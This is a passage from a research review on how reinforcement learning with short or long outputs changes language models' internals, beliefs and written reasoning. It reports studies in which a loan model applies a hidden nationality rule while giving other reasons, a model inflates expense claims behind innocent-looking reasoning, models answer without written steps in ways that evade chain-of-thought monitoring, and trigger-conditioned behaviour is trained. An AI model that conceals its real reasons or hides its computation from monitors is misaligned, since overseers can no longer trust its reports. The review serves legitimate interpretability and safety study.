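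The results of the two studies are compatible. Du and colleagues measured the model's starting point after a short period of RL, and Harrasse and colleagues measured the path it took after training that was mostly long imitation. A small change at the start can produce a large change in the path, because a slightly stronger tendency to begin a new step can lead a model into quite different text, and every sentence it writes alters the activations for the next. Harrasse and colleagues think that training reorganises dynamics already present in the base model. The dynamics they fitted to reasoning models lost 17 percent of their predictive fit when applied to base models, and those fitted to base models lost 25 percent when applied to reasoning models.

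One could have the trained model read the base model's reasoning to distinguish a change in how it processes text from a change in what it writes. If the longer-lasting states disappeared, training would have changed the procedure the model follows when writing and perhaps little else.

### A game small enough to check completely

No one can list everything a good solver should represent in mathematics. Such a list is much closer to possible for tic-tac-toe, because the game has only 5,478 legal positions and a program can compute the best moves in each. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on the game. The models wrote their reasoning in a thinking block before giving a move, and they earned rewards for a legal move, the right format and a best move.

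The 1.5B Qwen2.5 model chose a best move in 8 percent of positions before training and 72 percent after. Formatting can't explain this gain, since Nagar and Tan had forced the original model to use the required format. Memorised positions can't explain it either, because in another run they kept every rotation and reflection of the test boards out of the training data, and the model scored 71.9 percent on the test boards and 72.9 percent on the training ones. In whole games, the original model forfeited 121 of 160 by making illegal or unreadable moves, while the trained model forfeited none of 154.

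Nagar and Tan then used probes to find out which board properties they could read from a middle layer at the end of the prompt. The table gives the probes' AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Property of the board | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Early, middle or late in the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Pattern along a row, column or diagonal | 0.861 | 0.856 |
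| Strategic situation, such as a forced block | 0.686 | 0.684 |

After training, the model was nine times as likely to find a best move, but probes predicted the strategic situation from its activations no better than before. Probes that could detect more complicated patterns scored somewhat higher, but their scores didn't improve over training either.

According to Nagar and Tan, RL changed which properties dominate the representation. They drew a two-dimensional map of the activations using features from a sparse autoencoder. Before training, the map's main axis mostly separated boards by whose turn it was; after training, it mostly separated them by the stage of the game. Part of this change may come from the mapping method, t-SNE, which distorts distances. When they instead used the direction of greatest variance in the raw activations, the share of variance explained by whose turn it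 was fell from 15 to 6 percent, while the share explained by the stage of the game stayed at about 20 percent.

The researchers conclude that the model learned to make more use of information already in the prompt and did not develop strategic reasoning. The probes can't rule out strategic reasoning, because the researchers took the readings before the model had reasoned, a limitation they acknowledge. A player who finds threats by writing out the lines one by one doesn't need to have found them beforehand. The result is what one would expect if reasoning RL taught the model a written procedure and left its initial representation of the board unchanged.

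Some of the behavioural evidence supports their view. The model sometimes chose a best move even though its written reasoning described the board incorrectly. On pairs of boards that are rotations or reflections of each other, each with one best move, it chose matching moves only 60 to 63 percent of the time. A perfect player would always choose matching moves, but ordinary mistakes could also explain the lower score, since the model found the best move only 62 percent of the time on boards that had just one.

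Other evidence suggests more than picking up obvious cues. In positions with at most two legal moves, the model scored 83.1 percent where random legal play would score 76.0. With five or more legal moves, it scored 63.6 percent against 39.2 for random play. As a share of the possible improvement over chance,

$$\text{skill} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

this is about 30 percent in the nearly forced positions and 40 percent in the open ones.

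Activation patching located the model's choice of move late in the network. Nagar and Tan made 100 pairs of boards that differed only in the position of one opposing piece, which changed the best move. When they replaced the activations at the answer position in layer 25 of 28 with those from the other board, the model played the other board's best move in 66 pairs, compared with 10 without patching. The same replacement at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. So the middle layers, where the map had changed most, did not determine the move by themselves.

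### Does training on mathematics change the rest of the model?

If extended reasoning changed a model deeply, some of the change should appear in subjects outside the training data. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, rewarding correct answers and allowing responses of up to 16,000 tokens. They trained the other two with SFT on correct solutions from a larger Qwen3 model, using think-mode solutions for one and no-think-mode solutions for the other.

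The shift measures how far a model's representations moved during training. Each model was run on a set of questions, and its activations at every layer were reduced to coordinates along two main directions. These coordinates were then averaged over questions and layers, and the shift is the distance between the averages before and after training. Each cell of the table gives the average accuracy on four tests and, for trained models, the shift.

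| | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Non-reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT, no-think solutions | 32.3; 21.4 | 44.1; 10.9 | 29.0; 113.7 |
| SFT, think solutions | 49.8; 19.2 | 45.3; 6.7 | 21.1; 38.2 |
| RL | 53.8; 8.5 | 51.0; 3.5 | 53.2; 36.9 |

RL produced the best scores in all three groups and the smallest shifts. It also changed the model's choice of words much less than SFT did. On competition mathematics, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.084 after RL and 0.372 after SFT on no-think solutions. In a puzzle about imaginary units of weight, 15 tokens in the RL model's response would have ranked differently in the original model, compared with 390 in the response from the copy trained on think solutions.

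However, the size of the shift is a poor guide to what a model has lost. On the non-reasoning tests, RL and SFT on think solutions moved the representations almost equally far, but the RL model scored 53.2 and the SFT model 21.1. SFT on no-think solutions moved them about three times as far but did less damage than SFT on think solutions. An average position along two directions can miss a change in one particular belief, and it can move a lot when only style changes.

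The accuracy figures also partly measure whether a model answers in the required form. In HaluEval, one of the non-reasoning tests, models must tell factual content from hallucinated content, so guessing should score about 50. The original model scored 35.7, and SFT on think solutions reduced this to 2.3. Forgetting facts would not put a model so far below chance, so the fine-tuned model probably wrote reasoning where the test required a plain answer. The same caution applies to the improvements after RL. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. For RL on non-reasoning tests, the result is 29 percent, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from a single test of conversational question answering, where accuracy rose from 10.0 to 28.2.

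In a repeat of the comparison with a second dataset of 232,000 questions from many subjects, the shift on non-reasoning tests was 64.8 after RL and 118.2 after SFT, and only RL improved performance on those tests. Among models published by others, larger ones tended to shift less. One SFT recipe moved a 7B model by 206 on non-reasoning tests and a 32B model by only 7.5, yet the 32B model lost general performance too. One RL recipe moved both a Llama and a Qwen model by less than 1, so the small shifts under RL aren't limited to one model family.

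The two SFT copies come closest here to testing output length, since they learned from the same problems with longer or shorter solutions. The copy trained on shorter solutions shifted further in every group and gained much less in mathematics, which is evidence against the idea that longer outputs necessarily cause larger internal change. But the shorter, no-think solutions could still contain worked steps, and both copies learned by imitation, so the result may not apply to RL in which the model gives only final answers.

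Evidence from 2026 makes it hard to accept as a rule the popular claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes. The claim comes from the title of a 2025 paper cited by Huan and colleagues, whose own results seem to support it. But on Zhong and colleagues' story questions, SFT on bare answers succeeded on one type of question where direct-answer RL failed, and both forms of RL learned a shortcut. Harrasse and colleagues found that reasoning models, most of them trained by SFT, moved between hidden states in similar ways on several datasets, which doesn't look like memorization.

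Even in Huan and colleagues' experiment, both SFT copies improved on other kinds of reasoning and slightly outscored RL on a test of planning. Besides having a different training objective, SFT used a learning rate 50 times higher than RL and trained the model on another model's text rather than its own. Either difference could account for much of the shift. One could separate them by running SFT on the model's own correct responses, with updates as small as those in RL.

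### New ability or better use of an old one

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new abilities or only helps it make better use of those it has. As Du and colleagues summarise the dispute, some studies found that RL makes a model more likely to reach solutions it could already produce before training, but doesn't let it solve new problems. In some cases, even rewards unrelated to correctness raised accuracy. Other studies found that RL encourages correct reasoning, and that training for long enough extends the range of problems a model can solve.

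The usual test is to give the original model many attempts. Du and colleagues took 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5B model got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and sampled 64 answers to each from the original model. It solved every problem at least once, and on average 23.5 percent of its attempts succeeded, so correct solutions were not rare. Reactivation therefore explains the whole gain on these problems.

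On harder problems, it is less clear whether RL reactivates an old ability or teaches a new one. If a model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, 64 attempts have a 47 percent chance of including a success. If it solves the problem once in a thousand, the chance is 6 percent. Whether an ability counts as old therefore depends on how many attempts one allows. RL that makes a one-in-a-thousand success reliable would be reactivation only in a very weak sense, especially if the solution has many steps that must all be right.

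Prompting gives another estimate. In a separate comparison by Du and colleagues, a few examples in the prompt raised the original model's accuracy on school problems from 39.6 to 74.8 percent, while RL raised it to 76.0 percent. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised accuracy from 36.0 to 45.2 percent, while RL raised it to 61.4 percent. Examples therefore reproduced 97 percent of the RL gain on the school problems but only 36 percent on MATH-500. Any new ability would most likely be found in the remaining 64 percent of the MATH-500 gain, though some of that gain may reflect existing ability that a few examples failed to bring out.

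Training duration probably explains part of the disagreement. After the first 600 steps, Du and colleagues' model had learned to use answer tags. After the longer run, it had also gained about 11 percentage points in lenient accuracy. Huan and colleagues' RL run lasted only 140 steps and Nagar and Tan's lasted 2,240, compared with more than 8,200 for DeepSeek-R1. Studies of small models' internals after short runs may therefore be weak evidence of how much new ability long training can add.

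The four studies provide even less evidence about beliefs. None applied a truth probe or challenged a model on a claim, and they mostly tracked formatting, stages of reasoning and facts about a game board. The strongest evidence on what a model represents before it writes comes from tic-tac-toe, where extended reasoning left the readable information about strategy unchanged. So far there is no good reason to expect reasoning RL to change beliefs more than direct-answer RL does.

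A model that is allowed to write long outputs may still stop doing so. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, responses to the training questions shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while the reward stayed high. The model had begun to give bare answers, although no rule required it. On new problems it still wrote solutions of normal length, and its arithmetic features stayed active. It had apparently learned to map the questions it had seen many times directly to answers, while keeping a method of reasoning that it used on other problems.

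## How much of the answer is computed outside the written reasoning

A model can also keep writing reasoning that its answer no longer depends on. Du and colleagues' model stopped writing out steps for familiar questions, which anyone reading its responses would have noticed. When a model keeps writing the steps, an experimenter has to remove or alter them to find out whether they still affect the answer.

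### A loan model that did not give its real reason

Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Do models say what they learn?*, ran an experiment much like the bank's. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model to approve or reject $5,000 loans for invented applicants, each described by age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. In the main experiment, the right answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American. This was reasoning RL with a mild length limit, since the model had to write an analysis before its recommendation and the 512-token cap left room for its usual 300 or so. The reward depended on the format and the recommendation but not on the content of the analysis.

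The model learned the rule within about 150 steps and followed it for 99.5 percent of 2,000 new applicants, yet it never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9 percent of its responses, compared with 42.8 percent before training, usually in a summary of the application. Instead, its assessment of the other details changed with the applicant's nationality. Arditi and colleagues gave it applications from two 65-year-old men who differed only in nationality and who each spent $1,090 a year more than they earned. The model wrote that the deficit was a minor concern for the Canadian and that the American had a relatively high risk of default.

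A chat model may avoid citing nationality because its earlier training discouraged that, so the researchers also tried rules based on gender, age, education, occupation and income. The model learned all but one of them. It rarely gave the real criterion as its reason, except when the rule was the sensible one of approving people who earned more than they spent. When that rule was reversed, the model described surpluses as too small to support a loan and deficits as too small to matter. The judge model counted these explanations as citing income, because it rated each response separately and so couldn't detect the inconsistency between them. The reported rates therefore probably overstate how often the model disclosed the real rule.

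### Taking the analysis away

An essay on these results, *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), argues that such an analysis can be a leftover from training that no longer serves a function. If so, the model should still follow the rule when it can't write an analysis. Arditi tested this by starting the response at the recommendation. Agreement with the nationality rule fell from 99.5 percent to 73.6 percent under the original prompt, and to 81.3 percent under a prompt that asked only for a recommendation.

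The essay concludes that the model can do the work internally most of the time and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. But about half the applicants were Canadian, so guessing would score 50 percent. A fairer measure of how much the model relies on its writing is

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{A_{\text{written}} - A_{\text{immediate}}}{A_{\text{written}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $A$ is accuracy. For the two prompts, reliance is 52 and 37 percent, so the model kept roughly half to two-thirds of what it had learned. Some of the loss may come from the strange format, in which case the true reliance is lower.

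The essay explains how such text survives by describing a race between two ways of earning the reward. The model can write the rule down and follow it, or apply it inside the network without writing it. Both earn the same reward, so whichever becomes reliable first leaves little incentive to learn the other. The formula for the push on a written remark shows why. Suppose 2 percent of analyses state the nationality rule and always lead to the right answer. While the model is right half the time overall, the push towards stating the rule is 0.02 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.01. Once the unwritten route has raised overall accuracy to 95 percent, the push is 0.02 × (1 − 0.95) = 0.001. The model may never have started learning to write down the nationality rule, because the original model hardly ever gave nationality as a reason and RL can't reinforce a remark that the model doesn't sample.

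The other rules provide some support for this account. RL made citing the attribute more common where it had tended to accompany right answers before training, and rarer where it had tended to accompany wrong ones. Both changes were small, as expected if the model usually came to rely early in training on computing the answer outside the written reasoning.

Training should favor written reasoning when the task is too long for a single pass, because a model that doesn't write out its reasoning can't get the full reward. The essay's author still expects some redundancy. For example, a model might be able to do five lines of a 20-line proof in each pass and still write all 20. A length penalty would discourage this redundancy, and the author expects it would eventually eliminate the written analysis in the loan task.

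### The text as a store

Another test seems to contradict the idea that the analysis is a leftover. Arditi and colleagues took 1,200 responses in which the model had not mentioned nationality, changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the old analysis, and had the model make its recommendation again. About 85 percent of the recommendations stayed the same, whereas nearly all would have changed if the model had ignored the analysis.

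The two results are compatible if nationality influences the wording of the analysis and the model then bases its recommendation on that wording. The analysis would contain a decision the network had already made, but not the reason for it. Without an analysis, the model can still use nationality directly, though less reliably. The essay mentions this possibility in a footnote and treats it as a more roundabout form of internal reasoning.

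A commenter on the original post argued that the stored text was a convenient cache and that the model's dependence on it was fragile. The commenter reasoned that longer or noisier training should teach the model to ignore its analysis, because the analysis can mislead while the nationality in the prompt is perfectly reliable. Arditi agreed that the text was a cache but pointed out that the model could have learned to ignore its analysis from the start and hadn't. Nobody seems to have run the longer training that would settle the question.

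Another commenter objected that the analyses usually end by stating how likely the applicant is to repay. Freezing that sentence almost determines the recommendation, so the 85 percent might reflect one sentence rather than the whole analysis. In one follow-up run, the model could add to the old analysis before recommending, and 75 percent of recommendations stayed the same. In another, Arditi deleted the second half of each analysis and let the model write a new ending, and about 37 percent stayed the same. If the first half had no influence, that figure should have been close to zero, because the trained model almost always follows the nationality in the prompt. The stored decision therefore seems to be spread through the text.

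A model's answer doesn't always depend on its written reasoning. Someone who commented on the essay had trained a model to file expense claims, rewarding larger payments and penalising any explicit plan to lie. The model wrote innocent-looking reasoning and then inflated its claims, and it still inflated them when the commenter deleted the reasoning. The commenter failed to produce cheating that required planning and still escaped the penalty, which suggests that the model could cheat without writing out a plan only when the cheating followed a simple rule.

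The loan model learned an answer mapping during reasoning RL, so long outputs evidently don't prevent one. No one asked the model outside the loan task whether Canadians repay more reliably, so it is unknown whether it also learned that belief.

### Reading the answer before the text reaches it

Removing or swapping text puts a model in situations that never occurred in its training. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the final answer in the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b while the models reasoned normally. The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

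Ordinary linear probes, which read one token's activation, performed close to chance at every layer and position. The likely reason is that only certain tokens carry information about the answer, and their positions vary from one response to the next. Boppana and colleagues therefore used attention probes, which learn where to look. In a simple version, the probe gives the vector $h_t$ of each token up to the current position $T$ a weight

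$$w_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot h_t}}{\sum_{s \le T} e^{q \cdot h_s}}$$

and predicts the answer from the weighted average $\sum_{t \le T} w_t h_t$. Training sets the vector $q$, which determines the tokens that count most. The researchers trained these probes on reasoning cut off at random points, with the model's eventual answer as the target, whether or not it was correct.

The failure of single-token probes also matters for measuring beliefs. If a truth probe finds nothing at one token in the middle of a long chain of thought, the information may be at another token.

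Boppana and colleagues compared the probes with two other methods. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option. They also gave the unfinished text to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it to identify the answer reached so far, if any. On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were already highly accurate at the start of the reasoning, long before a conclusion appeared in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

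The researchers call reasoning performative when the model is internally confident of its answer but keeps writing without revealing it. Their index compares how fast the probe (or forced answering) and the text reader improve as the reasoning proceeds. A value near zero means they improve at about the same rate.

| Model and test | Probe against text reader | Forced answer against text reader |
|---|---|---|
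| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The difference between easy and hard questions is large for DeepSeek-R1 but much smaller for gpt-oss. Among versions of R1 with 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, a probe could read the answer earliest in the largest model on MMLU-Redux, while the probe for the smallest started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A strict output limit may therefore harm a large model less than experiments on small models suggest.

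A model can still change an answer that a probe detects early in its reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, it first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90 percent. At step 38, the model noted the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched answers. On a question about the phrase "New World Order", by contrast, the probe's confidence was over 90 percent from the start, and the model still went through all four options three times.

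Words of doubt were less frequent when the probe was confident throughout. In 215 of 522 responses on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at 90 percent or more from start to finish. Reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking together occurred in 2.0 percent of the steps in those responses and in 4.5 percent of the steps in the others. Their exact timing was less informative than their frequency, since they followed shifts in the probe in some comparisons, preceded them in others and often showed no relation to them.

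Much of the text DeepSeek-R1 wrote late in its reasoning made little difference to its answers. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the model as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97 percent of the original accuracy on MMLU-Redux and saved 68 percent of the tokens. Even on the hard questions in GPQA-Diamond, stopping at 80 percent confidence kept 97 percent of the accuracy and saved half the tokens.

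### First guesses and forced answers

A model's immediate answer can be nearly useless on a problem that it solves well with written reasoning. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2026) closed the thinking block before any reasoning and collected 64 immediate answers to each question. The table shows the accuracy of the most common immediate answer, followed by accuracy after normal reasoning, in percent.

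| Model | Counting letters | Logic puzzles | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8 → 99.2 | 29.4 → 54.0 | 3.3 → 76.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8 → 92.6 | 29.7 → 51.6 | 0.0 → 73.3 |
| R1-Distill, 14B | 17.3 → 73.3 | 24.9 → 27.2 | 0.0 → 63.3 |

Guessing on the AIME scores almost nothing, so DeepSeek-R1's reliance on written reasoning there is about 96 percent, far above the loan model's.

Even a poor first guess can affect what the model writes later. For each model and test, Dang and colleagues ranked the questions by how far the immediate guesses were from the reasoned answer. Reasoning was 21 to 43 percent longer in the half with the larger distances. The models took about as long to reach a first answer in both halves, and most of the extra text came afterwards, as they rechecked that answer. This suggests that the reasoning wasn't longer simply because the questions were harder.

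Two interventions support a causal effect. In the first, Dang and colleagues deleted the question from the prompt once the 14B model had reached an answer, so that the question could no longer lead the model to the same guess. This shortened the text after that point by 31 to 53 percent, with little or no loss of accuracy. On the 2024 AIME, the average response fell from 10,796 to 7,706 tokens.

The second intervention changed the guess itself by fine-tuning the 14B model on short statements that gave wrong answers to letter-counting questions it had guessed well. On those questions, its reasoning then averaged 455 tokens and its accuracy was 83.4 percent, compared with 356 tokens and 89.5 percent for a control model trained on wrong statements about other questions. Training on statements that gave the right answers to badly guessed questions had the opposite effect, with reasoning averaging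 412 tokens compared with 601 for the control. So training on short statements that contain no reasoning can change how a model reasons at length.

Training on shorter solutions hardly reduced the influence of first guesses. It shortened the 14B model's reasoning on letter counting by more than half, but questions with distant guesses still took 27 percent longer than the others, compared with 31 percent before.

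A third study, *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026), tracked how the answer develops during the reasoning. It cut the reasoning of five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at every tenth of its length and forced a one-token answer at each cut. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy ranged from 31 to 42 percent with no reasoning and from 49 to 73 percent with all of it. On MMLU-Pro, where a question can have ten options, the ranges were 40 to 50 percent and 61 to 79 percent. The models could answer many questions without written reasoning, but the reasoning raised accuracy considerably, most steeply in its last 40 percent.

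Full reasoning raised accuracy by 18 to 33 percentage points across the models and tests. Ballon and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with other text of the same length and found that the gain came from what the reasoning contained.

| Text placed before the answer | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
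| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |

These results look less favourable to early answers than those of Boppana and colleagues, partly because Ballon and colleagues checked forced answers against the correct answer, while Boppana and colleagues' probes predicted the answer the model would eventually give, right or wrong. Ballon and colleagues also used a harder benchmark, MMLU-Pro rather than MMLU-Redux, and mostly smaller models. Forced answers can be unreliable too. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell when it had its complete reasoning, because 27 percent of its traces contained a formatting command that made it favour option A.

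Ballon and colleagues also gave stronger models unfinished, mistaken reasoning from weaker ones. The stronger models often recovered if they could keep reasoning, but tended to repeat the wrong answer if they had to answer immediately. The loan model behaved similarly when given an analysis written for the other nationality. Text already in the context can strongly affect an immediate answer, even when the model could reach a better one.

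### What current models can do without writing

The immediate scores above come from models much weaker than the best systems of late 2026. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem models can solve without written working. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested solved problems estimated to take such a student about 6 minutes.

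Much of this ability seems to come from the original training on text. Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its perplexity,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

which is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the $N$ tokens that actually occur. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, found that lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without a chain of thought, as do some changes of architecture. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation. The same post mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers several times for each token. Looping would give the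 model more consecutive steps of computation before it writes anything.

In a model like GPT-6 Astra, direct-answer RL could reinforce answers that come from much longer internal computations than those in the small models used in most experiments on output limits. Under an exact-match reward, such a model might therefore learn something quite different from what the small models learned. No one has yet published an experiment that tests this.

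### Varying length and computation separately

Direct-answer RL and reasoning RL differ both in how much the model writes and in how much of the computation can pass through the text. The loan model wrote 300 tokens but could still do much of the task without them. An experimenter could separate the effects of these two differences by training four copies of a model on the same questions.

| Training format | Visible output | What the text can add to the answer |
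|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | One word | Nothing |
| Answer, then explanation | Long | Nothing, because the answer comes first |
| Fixed filler, then answer | Long | More parallel computation, but no intermediate results |
| Reasoning, then answer | Long | Intermediate results |

If beliefs changed in the second copy but not in the first, learning to produce explanations would be a likely cause. A difference between the third and fourth copies would suggest that the content of the reasoning was responsible. The experimenter should also compare the copies on questions that the model can answer in one pass and on questions that it can't, because it may need the written steps only for the latter.

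A further check is to measure how much the reasoning copy relies on what it writes. Suppose the bank trained a direct copy and a reasoning copy and found the same internal estimate of risk in both. If the reasoning copy made equally good decisions without its written analysis, the bank would have compared two models that answer directly, one of which also writes an analysis it doesn't need.

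## Whether short-answer training changes beliefs beyond the trained questions

Training a model to give one-word loan decisions might also change how it talks about job changes in ordinary conversation. No known study has tested for this kind of effect by training a model with RL on one-token or multiple-choice answers and then probing its beliefs. But supervised fine-tuning on equally short answers has had surprisingly wide effects, and for some tasks there is good reason to expect the same from direct-answer RL.

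### What models inferred from single numbers and coin flips

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on questions about where "City 50337" was relative to known cities. Each target answer was only a distance, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, or a compass direction, and no example revealed that City 50337 was Paris. They trained ten models, each on 5,045 examples for each of five disguised cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the disguised city, so a model could not identify it from a nearby landmark.

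When asked afterwards what City 50337 was, the models, without using a chain of thought, named the right city 56 percent of the time. On multiple-choice questions about local food, with the wrong options taken from neighbouring countries, they gave the right option an average probability of 57 percent. The models had learned more than a mapping from pairs of names to numbers, because training only on distances had connected a meaningless label to what they already knew about Paris.

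Some of the other targets were a single character. In one task, the model predicted coin flips by answering H or T. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time from an 80 percent coin with 90 percent confidence, so no single example could reveal the bias. The models weren't very accurate when asked about the bias, but those trained on the 80 percent coin gave that figure a higher probability than the others did. These probabilities were enough to identify the coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. In another task, GPT-3.5 was trained only on whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even. It later gave the correct value of each hidden variable an average probability of 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

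The models could also describe functions after training on their outputs. For example, given a random name for a function that turns 19 into 6, a model could often write the definition, which was to divide by three and round down. Because a model might give some simple definition regardless of what it had learned, the researchers used as a baseline how often it gave one function's definition when asked about another. With 19 functions, a model that always named one of them would average 1 in 19 on this baseline. The models beat the baseline on most of the simple functions. They were weaker at combining functions, beating it by 6 points when one function was applied after another and by 20 points when functions were added or subtracted.

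The models probably learned the hidden values during training, rather than recalling the training examples and working out the values when asked. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 examples in the prompt of a model that had not been fine-tuned, it essentially failed on the cities, the coins and the hidden variables.

The learning was unreliable, especially for complicated functions and for a version of the task in which the functions had no names. The models could often identify City 50337, but they were bad at giving its distance from places less than 2,000 km away, probably because they had never had to output such short distances in training. A model can therefore fail a test of what follows from a fact because of the outputs it was trained to give, even if it has learned the fact.

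Learning what an invented label refers to is also easier than changing a belief, because the model has no earlier belief about City 50337 to replace. The bank's model, by contrast, already associates many things with starting a new job.

### From supervised answers to rewarded ones

All of these experiments used SFT and not RL. For one-word answers, however, the two methods are closely related. If $p$ is the model's probability of the right answer, and only that answer earns a reward of 1, then the expected reward is also $p$. Its gradient is

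$$\nabla_\theta\, p = p\, \nabla_\theta \log p$$

SFT follows $\nabla_\theta \log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability of giving the correct answer. On any one question, the average update from direct-answer RL points in the same direction as the SFT update but is scaled by $p$. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the factor to about $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. On a two-option question that the model gets right half the time, the factor is 0.5 without the division and 1 with it. On a question it gets right 2 percent of the time, the factors are 0.02 and 0.14.

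This makes some of the supervised results much more relevant to RL than others. The researchers had added noise to the distances between cities, so the model would rarely receive an exact-match reward. The coin task would fail under RL for a different reason. SFT teaches the model to answer heads with a probability equal to the coin's bias. If RL instead rewarded the model for matching a recorded flip of the 70 percent coin, a model that answered heads with probability $q$ would have an expected reward of $0.7q + 0.3(1-q)$, which is highest when it always answers heads. The 80 percent coin would lead to the same behaviour, so the trained answers would no longer distinguish the two coins. The supervised evidence should apply best to RL when the model has to make a consistent choice between two options.

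### Describing a habit learned from multiple choice

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) used SFT to make models always pick the riskier (or always the safer) of two options, without labelling either option as risky. The models could then report that they were risk-seeking or cautious. This account comes from Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes both this experiment and the disguised cities one as cases of inferring a common pattern from many training examples.

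Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced the effect in Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google. Their questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and a request for a number from 0 to 100. They counted every response from the risk-trained model as an accurate self-description, although they had trained only a tiny addition to one layer. It changed the layer's output to

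$$h = Wx + c\,B(Ax)$$

where $W$ is the frozen original matrix, $B$ is a column of numbers, $A$ is a row and $c$ is a constant. Since $Ax$ is a single number, the addition can only supply more or less of one fixed vector, $B$.

The same study included two tasks with much longer outputs. Models trained to write insecure code described this habit correctly in 85 percent of responses. Models trained to steer a conversation until the user said a secret word described their habit correctly in 56 to 66 percent. The tasks used different models and questions, so these figures don't show that training on longer outputs hinders self-description, but they also provide no evidence that self-description requires it.

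Wang and colleagues explain the effect with a single vector. In Gemma 3, the trained addition pushed the activations along nearly the same line at every token they checked, even in a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. When they translated the vector of a safety-trained model into words, the results included "cautious" and "lowering". Vectors they trained directly, without changing any weights, worked about as well. They hypothesize that the original model already represents caution and risk, that many of its computations use these representations, and that fine-tuning pushes the activations towards one of them.

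That is a form of reactivation with wide effects, but it makes the self-descriptions weaker evidence of belief. A model pushed towards the concept of risk might choose the risky lottery and also answer "risk" when asked what it prefers, without having formed any belief about itself. Asking the model about other people could test this. If it also started describing pensioners as risk-takers, it would have acquired a general bias towards risk.

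In one experiment, the models learned a behaviour but couldn't describe it. Wang and colleagues trained models to make risky choices only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models did this almost perfectly on new examples, but when asked whether they had such a trigger, they did worse than the original model. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results when asking models about their triggers.

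The choice of weights to train also made a large difference. When Wang and colleagues repeated the city and function experiments with trained additions to every layer, the models could say almost nothing about the hidden city or function. Training additions to one well-chosen layer worked much better, probably because they overfitted less. The training answers were equally short in both cases, so short outputs alone neither guaranteed nor prevented broader learning.

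These results also complicate the use of probes. The learned vector for a disguised city or function had little in common with the difference between the model's activations for the real name and the codename, and repeated runs produced different vectors. A probe that looks for the usual representation of London might therefore miss a model's knowledge that a codename stands for London. Self-descriptions were similarly specific to each task. When Bozoukov and colleagues trained a model separately on risk and on insecure code, the two tasks' vectors had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, and removing one from the other made almost no difference.

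### What a readable trace shows

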